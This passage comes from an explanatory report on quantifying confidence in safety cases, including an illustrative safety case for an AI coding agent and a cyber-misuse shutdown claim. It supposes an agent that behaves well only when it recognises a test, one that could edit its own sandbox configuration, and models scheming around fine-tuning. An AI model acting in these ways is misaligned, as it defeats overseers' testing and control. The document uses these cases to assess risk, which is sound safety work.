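To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theories (T), the model that applies them to the case (M), and the calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

A theory or model only has to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many jobs but not for the orbits of electrons.

Ord and colleagues give examples to show how common calculation errors are. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a wrong dose can kill. Ord and colleagues guess that risk analysts are better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check their work, so they suggest an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation.

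The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's error was in the underlying theory. He estimated from heat conduction that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, when nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating the planet.

For the coding agent, the calculations include the script that checks the test results. The model includes the hazard list, the mix of tasks and the assumption that tasks are independent. Ord and colleagues treat the correctness of the calculations as independent of the theory and model. This seems optimistic for a small team in which one engineer chooses the model, writes the script and hopes the agent will pass.

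### No agreed reference class for new AI systems

To estimate how often arguments like the one under review fail, an assessor needs a reference class, a set of similar arguments already known to have held up or failed. Ord and colleagues try using scientific papers. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even that range is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

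AI safety cases have no comparable record, since hardly any have been tested in a way that would show whether they were right. An assessor could borrow the rate for biomedical papers, or use the few AI safety cases that outsiders have reviewed in depth, which would suggest a far higher rate of flaws. Neither choice is obviously correct.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this is a difference of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements. They can't avoid this by declining to estimate, because doing nothing is also a choice.

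That is a good case for making an estimate, but it doesn't show that a rough one will be good enough. In the table above, the overall risk rises from 2 to 101 in a million as the chance of a flaw rises from 0.1% to 10%. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, all these results are acceptable and nobody needs to settle the reference class. If the limit is 10 in a million, whether the risk is acceptable depends on the reference class, and the assessor should report that instead of picking a figure.

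### Hazards nobody has thought of

Kelvin could have estimated the probability that he had left out an important source of heat, even though he did not know that radioactive heating existed. Likewise, an assessor can doubt that a hazard list is complete without knowing what is missing.

In one example, a system is considered safe if its developers have eliminated two listed hazards. An older method based on Bayesian networks, which Graydon and Holloway of NASA had criticised, lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%. Bloomfield and Rushby instead make completeness a sideclaim and multiply confidence about the listed hazards by confidence in the sideclaim. An assessor who is 90% confident about the listed hazards and 85% sure the list is complete would therefore have 76.5% confidence in safety. If confidence in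 the list were 0.01%, Bloomfield and Rushby would reject the argument as unsound before calculating anything.

Multiplication accounts for the doubt correctly, but someone still has to estimate the 85%. One option is to have two teams list hazards separately. Suppose the first finds 12, the second finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's hazards. If it found two-thirds of all hazards, there are 15, and the teams have found 14 between them. This assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Two teams of physicists in Kelvin's day would have produced similar lists, and both would have omitted radioactivity. High overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the lists are complete, though low overlap is a reason to distrust them.

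It is better to find evidence that doesn't depend on the list. Physicists defending particle accelerators point out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon, many far more energetic, for as long as it has existed, without destroying it. If the argument works, it counts against every way such collisions could destroy a world, including ways nobody has imagined. For the coding agent, comparing the data with a backup after random tests provides similar evidence, though it would miss damage too rare or too slow to show up during the tests.

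### What the world is like if the claim is false

The formula also needs P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues call the hardest part to estimate. They use the Large Hadron Collider to show how much depends on it. A disaster would have killed 6.5 billion people, so keeping expected deaths below 1,000 meant keeping the risk below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for such a low figure without a further argument.

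Likelihood ratios raise the same difficulty, because they require the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as a benefit, since it makes assessors consider a contrary point of view. But the claim can be false in different ways, such as when an agent is slightly over the threshold or when it is deceiving its testers.

The assessor can deal with this by listing the ways the claim could be false. Suppose they are:

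- 80%: the agent makes slightly too many mistakes, and has a 30% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.
- 15%: it makes a great many mistakes, and is certain to fail.
- 5%: it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and is certain to pass.

If the claim is false, the probability of a clean record is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1, or 29%. The assessor can use this to calculate a likelihood ratio, but the clean record also changes the weights on the list of ways the claim could be false. The agent that recognises tests now makes up 17% of the remaining doubt, up from 5%, and after 10,000 clean tests it would make up nearly all of it.

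Passing tests can make a claim less likely to be false while raising the risk if it is false. An estimate of that risk made before the tests is out of date afterwards, and it is too low if the failures that tests can't catch are also the most harmful. Listing the possibilities shows readers which number to dispute, though it doesn't establish whether 5% was right.

### How the argument is divided

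An influential safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far higher than the stated risk. But someone who described the same analysis in ten longer steps and used the same error rate per step would get 0.1%.

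Graydon and Holloway found a similar problem with averaging. If a claim has two subclaims, with confidence of 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the first subclaim into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average of the 11 to 90.9% without any new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They say that arguments of this kind divide naturally, and that splitting a test campaign into ten smaller ones should lower confidence in each. They are right that it should fall, but keeping the average at 72.5% would require a fall from 95% to about 75%, and there is no reason to expect exactly that drop. Their formula for weighted averages offers a better answer. If the first subclaim covers half of the risk, its parts should share that half, which keeps the average at 72.5% however many parts there are.

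An assessor can estimate the probability of each step in a chain, assuming that the earlier steps hold. The product of these probabilities should equal the probability of the single large step that the chain replaces. If the assessor divides the argument in two different ways and gets different overall probabilities, their judgements are inconsistent and need to be reconsidered, but the mismatch doesn't show which result is right.

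### Flaws found without new data

The RHIC analysis had relied on the argument from cosmic rays. In 2005, five years after the machine started running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in that argument. Even if high-energy collisions sometimes destroyed planets, everyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed. They repaired the argument using an estimate of when planets formed, and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

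Bayes' theorem has no obvious way to account for a gap that an assessor finds in an argument just by thinking about it. In the standard Bayesian model, people already see everything that follows logically from what they believe. Evidence that an assessor already knows has a probability of 1, so conditioning on it again changes nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

One reply is to treat the discovery as evidence. Suppose the coding agent's assessor assigns a 5% chance to a serious gap in the argument. A reviewer then finds the gap mentioned earlier, that the agent could edit the script that configures its sandbox, and the company fixes it. The assessor should now estimate how likely a reviewer was to find a gap like this. Suppose the chance is 60% if other serious gaps remain, since those would suggest careless work, and 20% if none do. If the original 5% was for gaps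 other than this one, the odds of such a gap triple, and its probability rises from 5% to about 14%. Overall confidence in the agent drops from 94% to 90%, even though the known gap is closed.

If the reviewer had found nothing, the same figures would have lowered the 5% to 2.6%. An assessor who lets clean reviews raise their confidence must therefore let bad ones lower it, even when the team has fixed everything the reviewer found. In the RHIC case, the repaired argument gave a lower risk than the original, and someone who looked only at the new figure would miss that a published safety analysis had contained an error for years.

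This reply works best for a planned review, where the assessor can write down the 60% and the 20% beforehand. When a flaw comes as a complete surprise, they have to work out afterwards how probable it had seemed, and hindsight will affect the answer.

### Asking experts for probabilities

Most of these numbers have to come from people, and collecting them systematically is called elicitation. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

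People make well-known mistakes with probabilities. Suppose 1% of a population has a disease, and a test catches every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill, but the average answer in experiments is 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the explanation that people are reporting how strongly the evidence supports the claim, which they judge fairly well, instead of how probable the claim is. If so, an assessor shouldn't ask an expert for the final probability. It is safer to ask for the claim's starting probability and for how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, then calculate the final probability separately.

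Experts also have motives. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who write a safety case for their own system are trying to show that it is safe rather than find out whether it is. Barrett and colleagues therefore want outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest a "blue team" that assesses the risk and a "red team" that tries to show there is one, with several rounds of criticism between them.

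Many practitioners are unconvinced that quantitative methods belong in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of these methods and one had a positive view. The practitioner with the positive view had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on priors.

### A panel of 50 language models

Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with a language model. They ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave each a role, such as futurist or macroeconomist. The copies produced probabilities in up to five rounds and received a summary of the panel's answers between rounds. The process stopped early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. In calculating the final figure, the researchers gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

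Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. All the questions had known outcomes and were posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans could use later news. Calibration means that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. It is useful, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated. Barrett and colleagues attribute the panel's better score to its probabilities being less extreme than the humans'.

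They then asked the panel about eight defeaters from a published template for a safety case on cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, with the highest for attackers' own datasets undermining the evaluation. It gave the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, a probability of 19%. In ten repeated runs, the standard deviations were between four and seven percentage points.

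These figures are hard to interpret. The forecasting questions had definite outcomes, but a defeater such as "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has none, and the word "may" makes it hard to deny. Seven answers within 11 points of each other could mean that the defeaters are about equally likely, or that the model tends to answer "about two-thirds" when a worry sounds reasonable. The test on Metaculus questions can't distinguish these explanations. Barrett and colleagues describe the approach as experimental and expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

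The experiment also used a small model that is now far out of date. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with people who have exceptional forecasting records on the ForecastBench benchmark, though the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation. In direct contests run by Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer, far too small to show that the professionals were better.

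A new panel built from current systems would therefore deserve to be taken much more seriously. But the questions in those contests resolve within months, often with plenty of news to search. The contests don't show that AI systems can judge whether a hazard list is complete, and nobody can score such a judgment until a missing hazard turns up. An assessor could get closer to testing this by asking questions that do resolve, such as "Will the outside reviewers find a serious hazard that isn't on the list by the end of the month?" After a few dozen of these, the company would have a record of how well its experts and models judge safety arguments.

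### Agreement among copies of one model

Barrett and colleagues present the small spread between runs as an advantage, because human experts often disagree widely. The small spread shows that the method is repeatable, but it is weak evidence that the answers are right, because copies of one model share the same training and so the same misconceptions. Assigning one copy the role of an economist doesn't give it knowledge the others lack. The copies will probably agree even when they are wrong, so the likelihood ratio for their agreement is close to 1.

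Even different models make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. By the variance formula used earlier for cross-validation, the average of 50 forecasts with that correlation is only as reliable as the average of 1.3 independent ones. At 0.2, a plausible figure for people, 50 forecasts are as reliable as about 4.6 independent ones. Fifty copies of a single model are probably equivalent to fewer than 1.3, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models with the same developer or base architecture. It also found higher correlations between more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem.

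Voting doesn't reliably help either. When language models got a question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted. In the summer 2026 forecasting contest, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, much further than the ten best bots did.

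Barrett and colleagues' procedure makes agreement even less informative, because it shows each copy the others' answers and gives extra weight to copies that don't change their own. Disagreement may be more useful. On the Metaculus questions, the panel tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. An assessor could flag questions with a wide spread of answers for human attention, without assuming that the rest can be skipped. The Colombian result also suggests asking the models for objections instead of votes, since a single model that spots a real gap in the argument is useful even if the other 14 miss it.

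## Combining confidence through the steps of the argument

So far, the coding agent's assessor has judged one claim from the evidence directly beneath it. Most safety cases have several layers of claims, and the assessor has to work out how confident to be in the top claim, given their confidence in the claims at the bottom. Bloomfield and Rushby do this one step at a time, starting from the evidence.

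The simplest step has a single subclaim. In one of their examples, a team measures how thoroughly its tests exercised a program and infers from the result that the program has no unreachable code. Suppose the assessor has 80% confidence in the measurement, 90% in a sideclaim (perhaps that the team measured the compiled program and not its source code), and 95% in the inference. Confidence in the conclusion is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68.4%.

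For the coding agent, the verification and the 1,000 clean tests gave 95.7% confidence (before rounding) that the agent takes a harmful action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. That figure depends on the sideclaim that the test tasks resemble the ones to come. If the assessor is 95% sure of the sideclaim, confidence in the company's claim is

0.957 × 0.95 = 0.909.

The 95.7% must be confidence in the claim assuming the sideclaim is true, and it is, because the calculation treated the test tasks as a random sample of the work. The 95% must be the assessor's confidence in the sideclaim after seeing the results, since a clean record is slight evidence that the tests were too easy.

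Even then, 90.9% is a lower bound, because the claim could still be true if the sideclaim is false. If the claim were certain to be true in that case, confidence would be 95.9%. An assessor who reports 90.9% should not count the same doubt again by applying the previous section's 5% chance of a flawed argument.

Steps with several subclaims are harder, because the right calculation depends on how the subclaims are related. Suppose the assessor's confidence in three subclaims is 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The December 2025 edition of Bloomfield and Rushby's report, which Bloomfield and Rushby revised in March 2026, compares these rules:

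| Rule | Calculation | Result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | The claim needs all three, and nobody knows how they depend on each other |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | The claim needs all three, and they are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The claim needs all three, and the assessor judges each one assuming the earlier ones are true |
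| Weighted partition | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 | Each subclaim covers its own share of the possible situations |
| Greatest single value | largest of the three | 0.90 | Any one is enough, but the doubts overlap completely |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | Any one is enough, and the doubts are independent |

The remaining doubt is 150 times larger in the top row than in the bottom row. (The report's printed formula for the weighted partition swaps the last two confidences, which would give 0.86. The order shown here gives the report's stated result.)

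### When the claim needs every subclaim

The doubts about the three subclaims are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The probability that at least one subclaim is false is at most the sum of these doubts, 0.45, and it equals 0.45 only if no two are ever false together. The probability that all three are true is therefore at least 0.55. This is called a Fréchet bound. It holds however the subclaims depend on each other, so it does not require independence, which Barrett and colleagues list among its assumptions.

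The probability that all three subclaims are true is highest when the doubts overlap as much as possible. If the other two subclaims are false only when the 0.80 subclaim is also false, that probability is 0.80. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), on estimating confidence for AI agents, gives the same two limits and points out that the separate confidences can't narrow them. An assessor who knows only the three numbers can therefore say only that the probability is between 0.55 and 0.80.

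If the three subclaims were independent, confidence in all three would be the product of the individual confidences, 0.612. The conditional chain doesn't require independence, but the assessor has to judge how confident to be in each subclaim if the earlier ones are true. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, confidence in the second subclaim is 0.89 if the first is true, and confidence in the third is 0.95 if the first two are true. Both are higher than the unconditional 0.85 and 0.80, so these subclaims tend to be true together, and the result rises to 0.761. With independent subclaims, the chain would give the same result as the product.

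Sum of doubts is also useful for the small doubts that a developer decides to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an automated code analyser that can't settle some questions and leaves them to human reviewers, who might get one wrong. They say ten such doubts might be acceptable but not 100. If each has a 0.1% chance of hiding a real fault, the chance of at least one fault is at most 1% with ten doubts and 10% with 100. These bounds hold even if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

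A false subclaim doesn't always make the claim above it false. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a Bayesian network method by Hobbs and Lloyd that allows for this. In its NoisyAND step, the "link weight" is how far belief in the parent claim falls if one subclaim alone is false. "Leakage" is the probability that the parent is false even if every subclaim is true. With no leakage, independent subclaims and link weights of 1, the usual NoisyAND formula gives the product of the subclaims' probabilities, 0.612. If each false subclaim only halves belief in the parent, the result is 0.95 × 0.925 × 0.90, or about 0.79. The method needs an extra number for every link, and someone has to justify each one.

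Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product rule and the sum-of-doubts rule for whole safety cases, but withdrew that recommendation for general use in a note added in August 2025. Under both rules, the figure for the top claim depends only on the figures at the bottom of the argument, regardless of how the argument connects them. Deleting a branch also raises confidence, because it removes that branch's doubts. They had replied that the step above the deleted branch would no longer be logically sound and would need repair, but this relies on human judgement to correct a number that moved in the wrong direction.

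### A claim about shutting down an AI system

Barrett and colleagues tried both of the older rules on part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The claim is that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its AI system offline. The argument divides the time between three subclaims:

- Detection: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
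- Revision: staff update the safety case within five days of detecting an attack.
- Removal: staff take the system offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

A sideclaim states that these activities follow each other without delay. Each subclaim also has its own evidence and its own sideclaim, which makes seven components in all. Barrett and colleagues chose these values as illustrations:

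| Subclaim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in its sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

With 0.8 confidence in the sideclaim about delays, the product rule gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or 0.174, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a lower bound of 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. A probability can't be negative, so this bound is no better than 0, which holds for any claim.

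Barrett and colleagues then calculated how much confidence each component would need for 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven have equal confidence p, the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95 and the product requires p⁷ = 0.95. Both give about 99.3%, because doubts this small can overlap very little. They consider 99.3% extremely hard to reach for any of these components, and this argument is only a fragment of a larger case. With 50 components, each would need about 99.9%.

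Low figures like these can still help the developer decide what to work on. One defeater in the fragment is historical evidence that novel attacks sometimes go unnoticed for weeks. Refuting it would raise the evidence for detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and the overall product from 0.17 to 0.25. Another is evidence that decision-makers ignore shutdown procedures when under pressure to keep a system online. Refuting that would raise the evidence for removal from 0.8 to 0.9, but the overall product only to 0.20. Under the product rule, refuting the detection defeater always multiplies the result by 1.42 and refuting the shutdown defeater by 1.125, so their ranking doesn't depend on the other five figures.

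Barrett and colleagues doubted that the subclaims were independent. The same team, budget and research might support detection, revision and removal, and the decision to take the system offline would depend on what monitoring had found. A team that did well at one of the three would probably do well at the others. If the assessor had judged each subclaim separately, multiplying the confidence levels would therefore give too low a result.

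Bloomfield and Rushby's reanalysis treats the fragment as a conditional chain. Staff can't revise the safety case in response to an attack that nobody has detected, and the revision deadline only starts when someone detects it. The removal deadline likewise starts only once the safety case has failed. On this reading, the three confidences are already conditional, and the chain is

P(detection) × P(revision | detection) × P(removal | detection and revision) = 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218.

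The arithmetic is the same as before but no longer requires independence, and Bloomfield and Rushby call the result exact. They leave out the sideclaim about delays. Including it would bring the figure back to 0.174.

The 21.8% is exact as the probability that staff meet all three deadlines, provided that the people who supplied the numbers were answering the conditional questions. Assuming no delays between activities, it is a lower bound on confidence in the seven-day claim, because the developer can miss a deadline and still finish in time. For example, if detection takes two days, revision three and removal one, the developer misses its detection deadline but finishes in six days. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point when they say that a quick revision could leave more time for removal. A developer with records from drills could estimate the total time directly and see how often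 a fast step makes up for a slow one.

### When one subclaim would be enough

In some arguments, each subclaim is a separate reason to believe the same conclusion. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90%. The conclusion is wrong only if both methods have missed unreachable code. If they fail independently, the probability of this is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, and confidence in the conclusion is 99.5%.

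Assurance 2.0 still requires an assessor to judge every subclaim true before accepting the claim above. Bloomfield and Rushby use the probability alongside this logical check, not as an alternative to it. They reconcile the two by thinking of each subclaim as eliminating some of the ways in which the parent claim could be false. The assessor checks that both subclaims are true, and the probability measures how many of these ways at least one of them has eliminated.

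When one subclaim is enough to support a claim, a shared cause that makes the subclaims true or false together makes it more likely that they all fail at once, so multiplying the doubts overstates confidence in the claim. In the shutdown example, where the claim needs every subclaim, the same dependence raises confidence above the product of the subclaims' confidences. With 49% confidence in each of two subclaims, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence in the claim, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if both methods eliminate the same concerns, to 98%, if they eliminate entirely different ones.

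Littlewood and Wright, whose two-legged arguments came up earlier, warn against assuming that two legs give 99% confidence together if each gives 90% alone. They cite studies of backup systems built to different designs, which found independence "extremely elusive", and suspect that arguments have the same problem.

The safe choice is the highest single value. If static analysis eliminates only concerns that testing has already eliminated, it adds nothing, and confidence stays at 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this containment and consider it useful only as a conservative limit when nobody can justify independence. Assessors of AI systems will often be in that position, so the limit is of considerable use to them. If two test suites come from the same developer and use the same checking script, an assessor can always report the better result, but should go higher only with some evidence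 that the suites fail for different reasons.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow for imperfect independence with a sideclaim that the methods are diverse enough. With 90% confidence in the sideclaim, they multiply 99.5% by 0.9 and get 89.5%. They take this to show that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% that testing gives alone, so on this calculation a favourable static analysis has reduced confidence just because it might not be independent. A better calculation falls back on the greatest single value if the sideclaim is false:

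0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905.

Confidence is then about 99%, and it can't fall below 95% however doubtful the independence of the two methods is. This assumes that the 95% would still hold if the methods shared a weakness. A flaw that undermined both, like the shared blind spots discussed earlier, would mean lowering the 95% too.

### Averaging over hazards

Other arguments divide a claim by hazard, component or operating condition. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system that faces two hazards and divide the possibilities into three: hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone, and everything else, including both hazards at once. They assign 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk to these cases and suppose 90%, 95% and 80% confidence in the matching subclaims. The weighted average is

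0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905.

A 99% sideclaim that the cases don't overlap and leave nothing out lowers this to 89.6%.

But if the assessor is only 80% sure that the system copes with "everything else", the probability that it copes with all three cases is at most 80%. If the subclaims are independent, the probability is 68.4%. Without assuming independence, adding up the doubts shows only that it is at least 65%.

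The 90.5% average is the probability that the system copes with one hazardous situation drawn from the mix. It comes from the law of total probability, which applies when exactly one of the cases occurs. There is a 60% chance that the situation involves hazard 1 alone and a 90% chance that the system copes with that hazard, and the calculation includes the other cases in the same way. The 80% limit applies to the claim that the system copes with every situation. That claim requires all three subclaims to be true, and the weights don't affect it.

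The right rule therefore depends on the scope of the claim. The average suits "the system will cope with the next hazardous situation", but "the system copes with all identified hazards", which is closer to what most safety cases claim, needs one of the rules for claims that depend on every subclaim. The difference grows with use, because rare cases eventually occur. If a tenth of hazardous situations fall under "everything else", and they arise independently, a system that can't cope with them has a 99.5% chance of failing at least once in the first 50 hazardous situations.

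The claim about the coding agent is that its rate of harmful action is below 1 in 1,000 on average over bug fixes (70% of tasks), package updates (20%) and new tests (10%). Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 for bug fixes, 95% for package updates and 80% for new tests. The weighted average of these confidences is 90%, but that is the probability that a randomly chosen task is of a kind that meets the threshold, not the assessor's confidence that the average rate does.

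If every kind of task meets the threshold, the average does too, so adding up the doubts gives at least 65% confidence in the company's claim. The average might also meet the threshold when one kind of task doesn't, for example if new tests are slightly too risky and bug fixes are very safe. Confidence in the claim could therefore be anywhere from 65% to 100%, depending on how far any kind of task misses the threshold, which the three confidences don't measure. The company avoided the problem by drawing its 1,000 test tasks from the whole mix and estimating the overall rate directly.

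Under one interpretation, 90.5% is also right for a claim about every situation. Bloomfield and Rushby say that each confidence is relative to its own partition. Suppose the assessor starts by assuming that the system has exactly one flaw, with a 60% chance that it concerns hazard 1 alone, 30% that it concerns hazard 2 alone and 10% that it lies elsewhere. The 80% then means that if the flaw would be in "everything else", there is an 80% chance that the evidence has ruled it out. The remaining probability of a flaw there is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, so the assessor is 98% sure of that subclaim rather than 80%.

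The corresponding doubts about hazards 1 and 2 are 6% and 1.5%. Adding all three gives 9.5%, so the probability that all the subclaims are true is 90.5%. The weighted average is now a sum of doubts that already include the weights. An expert asked "How sure are you that the system copes with everything else?" probably won't give this kind of answer. To use the average for a claim about every situation, assessors have to ask specifically how sure the expert would be if the danger lay there.

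### Whether checking soundness first is enough

Averages can hide a weak subclaim. In the hazard example, lowering confidence in "everything else" from 80% to 50% reduces the average only to 87.5%. The average is still 82.5% when that confidence is 0%, meaning the assessor is certain that the system can't cope.

Bloomfield and Rushby, responding to similar examples from Graydon and Holloway, argue that assessors would never get as far as the calculation. Assessors using Assurance 2.0 check the logic first, and nobody could judge a subclaim to be true with very low confidence in it. Its parent claim and every claim above that would then lack support until the developers repaired the case.

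This answer is good when confidence is close to zero, but less convincing at 80%, or even 60%. Once an assessor has accepted a subclaim as true, the logical check doesn't distinguish a barely acceptable one from a nearly certain one. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this, and say the probabilities are partly meant to expose weak subclaims that the logical check let through. A weighted average does this poorly, especially when the weak subclaim has a small weight. Bloomfield and Rushby also give no figure for how confident an assessor must be before accepting a subclaim.

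As a partial remedy, their report recommends keeping the product and the sum of doubts as supplementary checks, because both are highly sensitive to a weak subclaim. In the hazard example, an assessor could report the 90.5% average with the 65% sum of doubts and the lowest single confidence, 80%. If these figures differed widely, the reader would know to check which sort of claim the average is meant to support.

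### A network for an unreliable test oracle

None of these rules handles a doubt that affects several parts of the argument in different ways, so Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian network for such cases. Their example adapts Littlewood and Wright's two-legged network by removing the verification leg. It first appeared, with the same numbers, in Rushby's *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015).

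The claim is that a piece of software is correct, and the evidence is that it passed its tests. Developers write both the software and the test oracle from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can spoil both. The network uses these probabilities:

- The specification is correct with probability 99%.
- The software is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it isn't.
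- The oracle is correct with probability 95% if the specification is correct, and 2% if it isn't.

The chance of passing the tests depends on both the software and the oracle:

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct software | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect software | 5% | 30% |

Before any testing, the software has a 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50, or 98.5%, chance of being correct. Bloomfield and Rushby report that correct software passes 98.53% of the time and incorrect software 33.07% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 3. A pass therefore raises confidence only to 99.49%. If the software fails its tests, it still has a 59.21% chance of being correct, because it was very likely to be correct beforehand and a bad oracle wrongly fails half of correct software.

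The oracle is the weak point but is hard to check directly, so Bloomfield and Rushby add a check on whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests based on it would probably reveal whether it is correct. A correct specification gets a high testability rating 95% of the time, and an incorrect one 20% of the time. When the specification is correct, the oracle has a 99% probability of being correct if the rating is high and 70% if it is low.

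Suppose the developers test the software only if its specification has a high rating. Incorrect software now passes 13.33% of the time and correct software 99.45%, so the likelihood ratio is about 7.5. Confidence after a pass rises to 99.85%, which cuts the remaining doubt from 0.51% to 0.15%. Failing the tests is also stronger evidence that the software is incorrect, and the probability that failed software is correct drops to 36.33%. The high rating helps because it makes a correct specification more probable and makes the oracle more trustworthy when the specification is correct.

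The printed probabilities give slightly different results, 99.79% after a pass and 99.91% with the check on the specification. To get the reported figures, a bad oracle would have to pass incorrect software about 86% of the time instead of 30%. Rushby's 2015 paper has the same discrepancy. The check helps with either value, and Rushby says that the numbers were "plucked from the air". But changing this one entry more than doubles the doubt that remains after a pass, from 0.21% to 0.51%. Few developers could estimate this entry from data, because they would need examples of faulty software judged by a faulty oracle.

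Bloomfield and Rushby also evaluate the same argument without a network. They assign 99% to the specification, 97% to passing the tests and 92% to the oracle, and average them to get 96%. Improving the oracle to 98% raises the average to 98%. This identifies the oracle as the weak point, but the average isn't justified, because a correct specification, a correct oracle and passed tests can all occur together. Averaging would make sense only if they were separate situations of which exactly one occurs. If the argument needs all three, the probability that they all hold can't exceed 92%, and it would be 88% if they were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the simpler calculation ignores real dependencies, and recommend a network for arguments like this.

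Bloomfield and Rushby still prefer the simple rules as the default. Software can't derive a network from a safety case, because the safety case shows which claims support which but not which doubts have a common cause. Someone who understands the system has to add that, and they expect that drawing the arrows will usually show whether a simple rule is good enough. For combinations of evidence that come up often, such as testing plus static analysis, they would rather researchers established once which faults each method finds, so that assessors don't have to invent a new network every time.

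## Carrying confidence from tested contexts to deployment

The assessor is 90.9% confident that the coding agent takes a harmful action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 bug fixes, package updates and new tests. Suppose that after release, staff also ask the agent to migrate databases, and migrations grow to 10% of its tasks. The scope statement never included them, and nobody tested them. If the agent does harm in 5% of migrations and in exactly 1 in 1,000 of its other tasks, its overall rate is

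0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059,

or 5.9 in 1,000. The assessor has no reason to change the 90.9%, because the original claim doesn't cover migrations. But a manager who remembers only "1 in 1,000" now underestimates the risk almost sixfold. Improving the agent's tested skills would hardly help. If its rate on the other tasks fell to 1 in 10,000, the overall rate would still be 5.1 in 1,000.

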